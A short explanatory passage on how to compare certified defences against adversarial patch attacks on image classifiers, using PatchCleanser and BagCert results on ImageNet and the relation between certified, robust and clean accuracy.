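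A certificate for one perturbation set also holds for any smaller set inside it, so two defences certified against different sets can still be compared if the one with the larger set certifies a higher share of images. PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of its ImageNet sample against every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, while BagCert certified 27.8% of ImageNet images against only 1% squares. PatchCleanser has the better certificate because its figure is higher even though it covers more patches. If its figure had been lower, the comparison would not have shown which certificate was better.

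Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a defence with higher certified accuracy isn't always more robust. If one defence certifies 60% of images and another 50%, the second may still be more robust but harder to analyse. The first is proven more robust only if its certified accuracy exceeds an upper bound on the second's robust accuracy, such as the second's accuracy under an attack.

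If the attacker may leave the image unchanged, clean accuracy is also an upper bound on accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against 2% patches is 62.1%, while BagCert's clean accuracy is 45.3%. PatchCleanser is therefore more accurate on that test set under the worst allowed attack than BagCert is under no attack. This is partly because PatchCleanser uses a much stronger classifier, which BagCert can't use because it needs small receptive fields.
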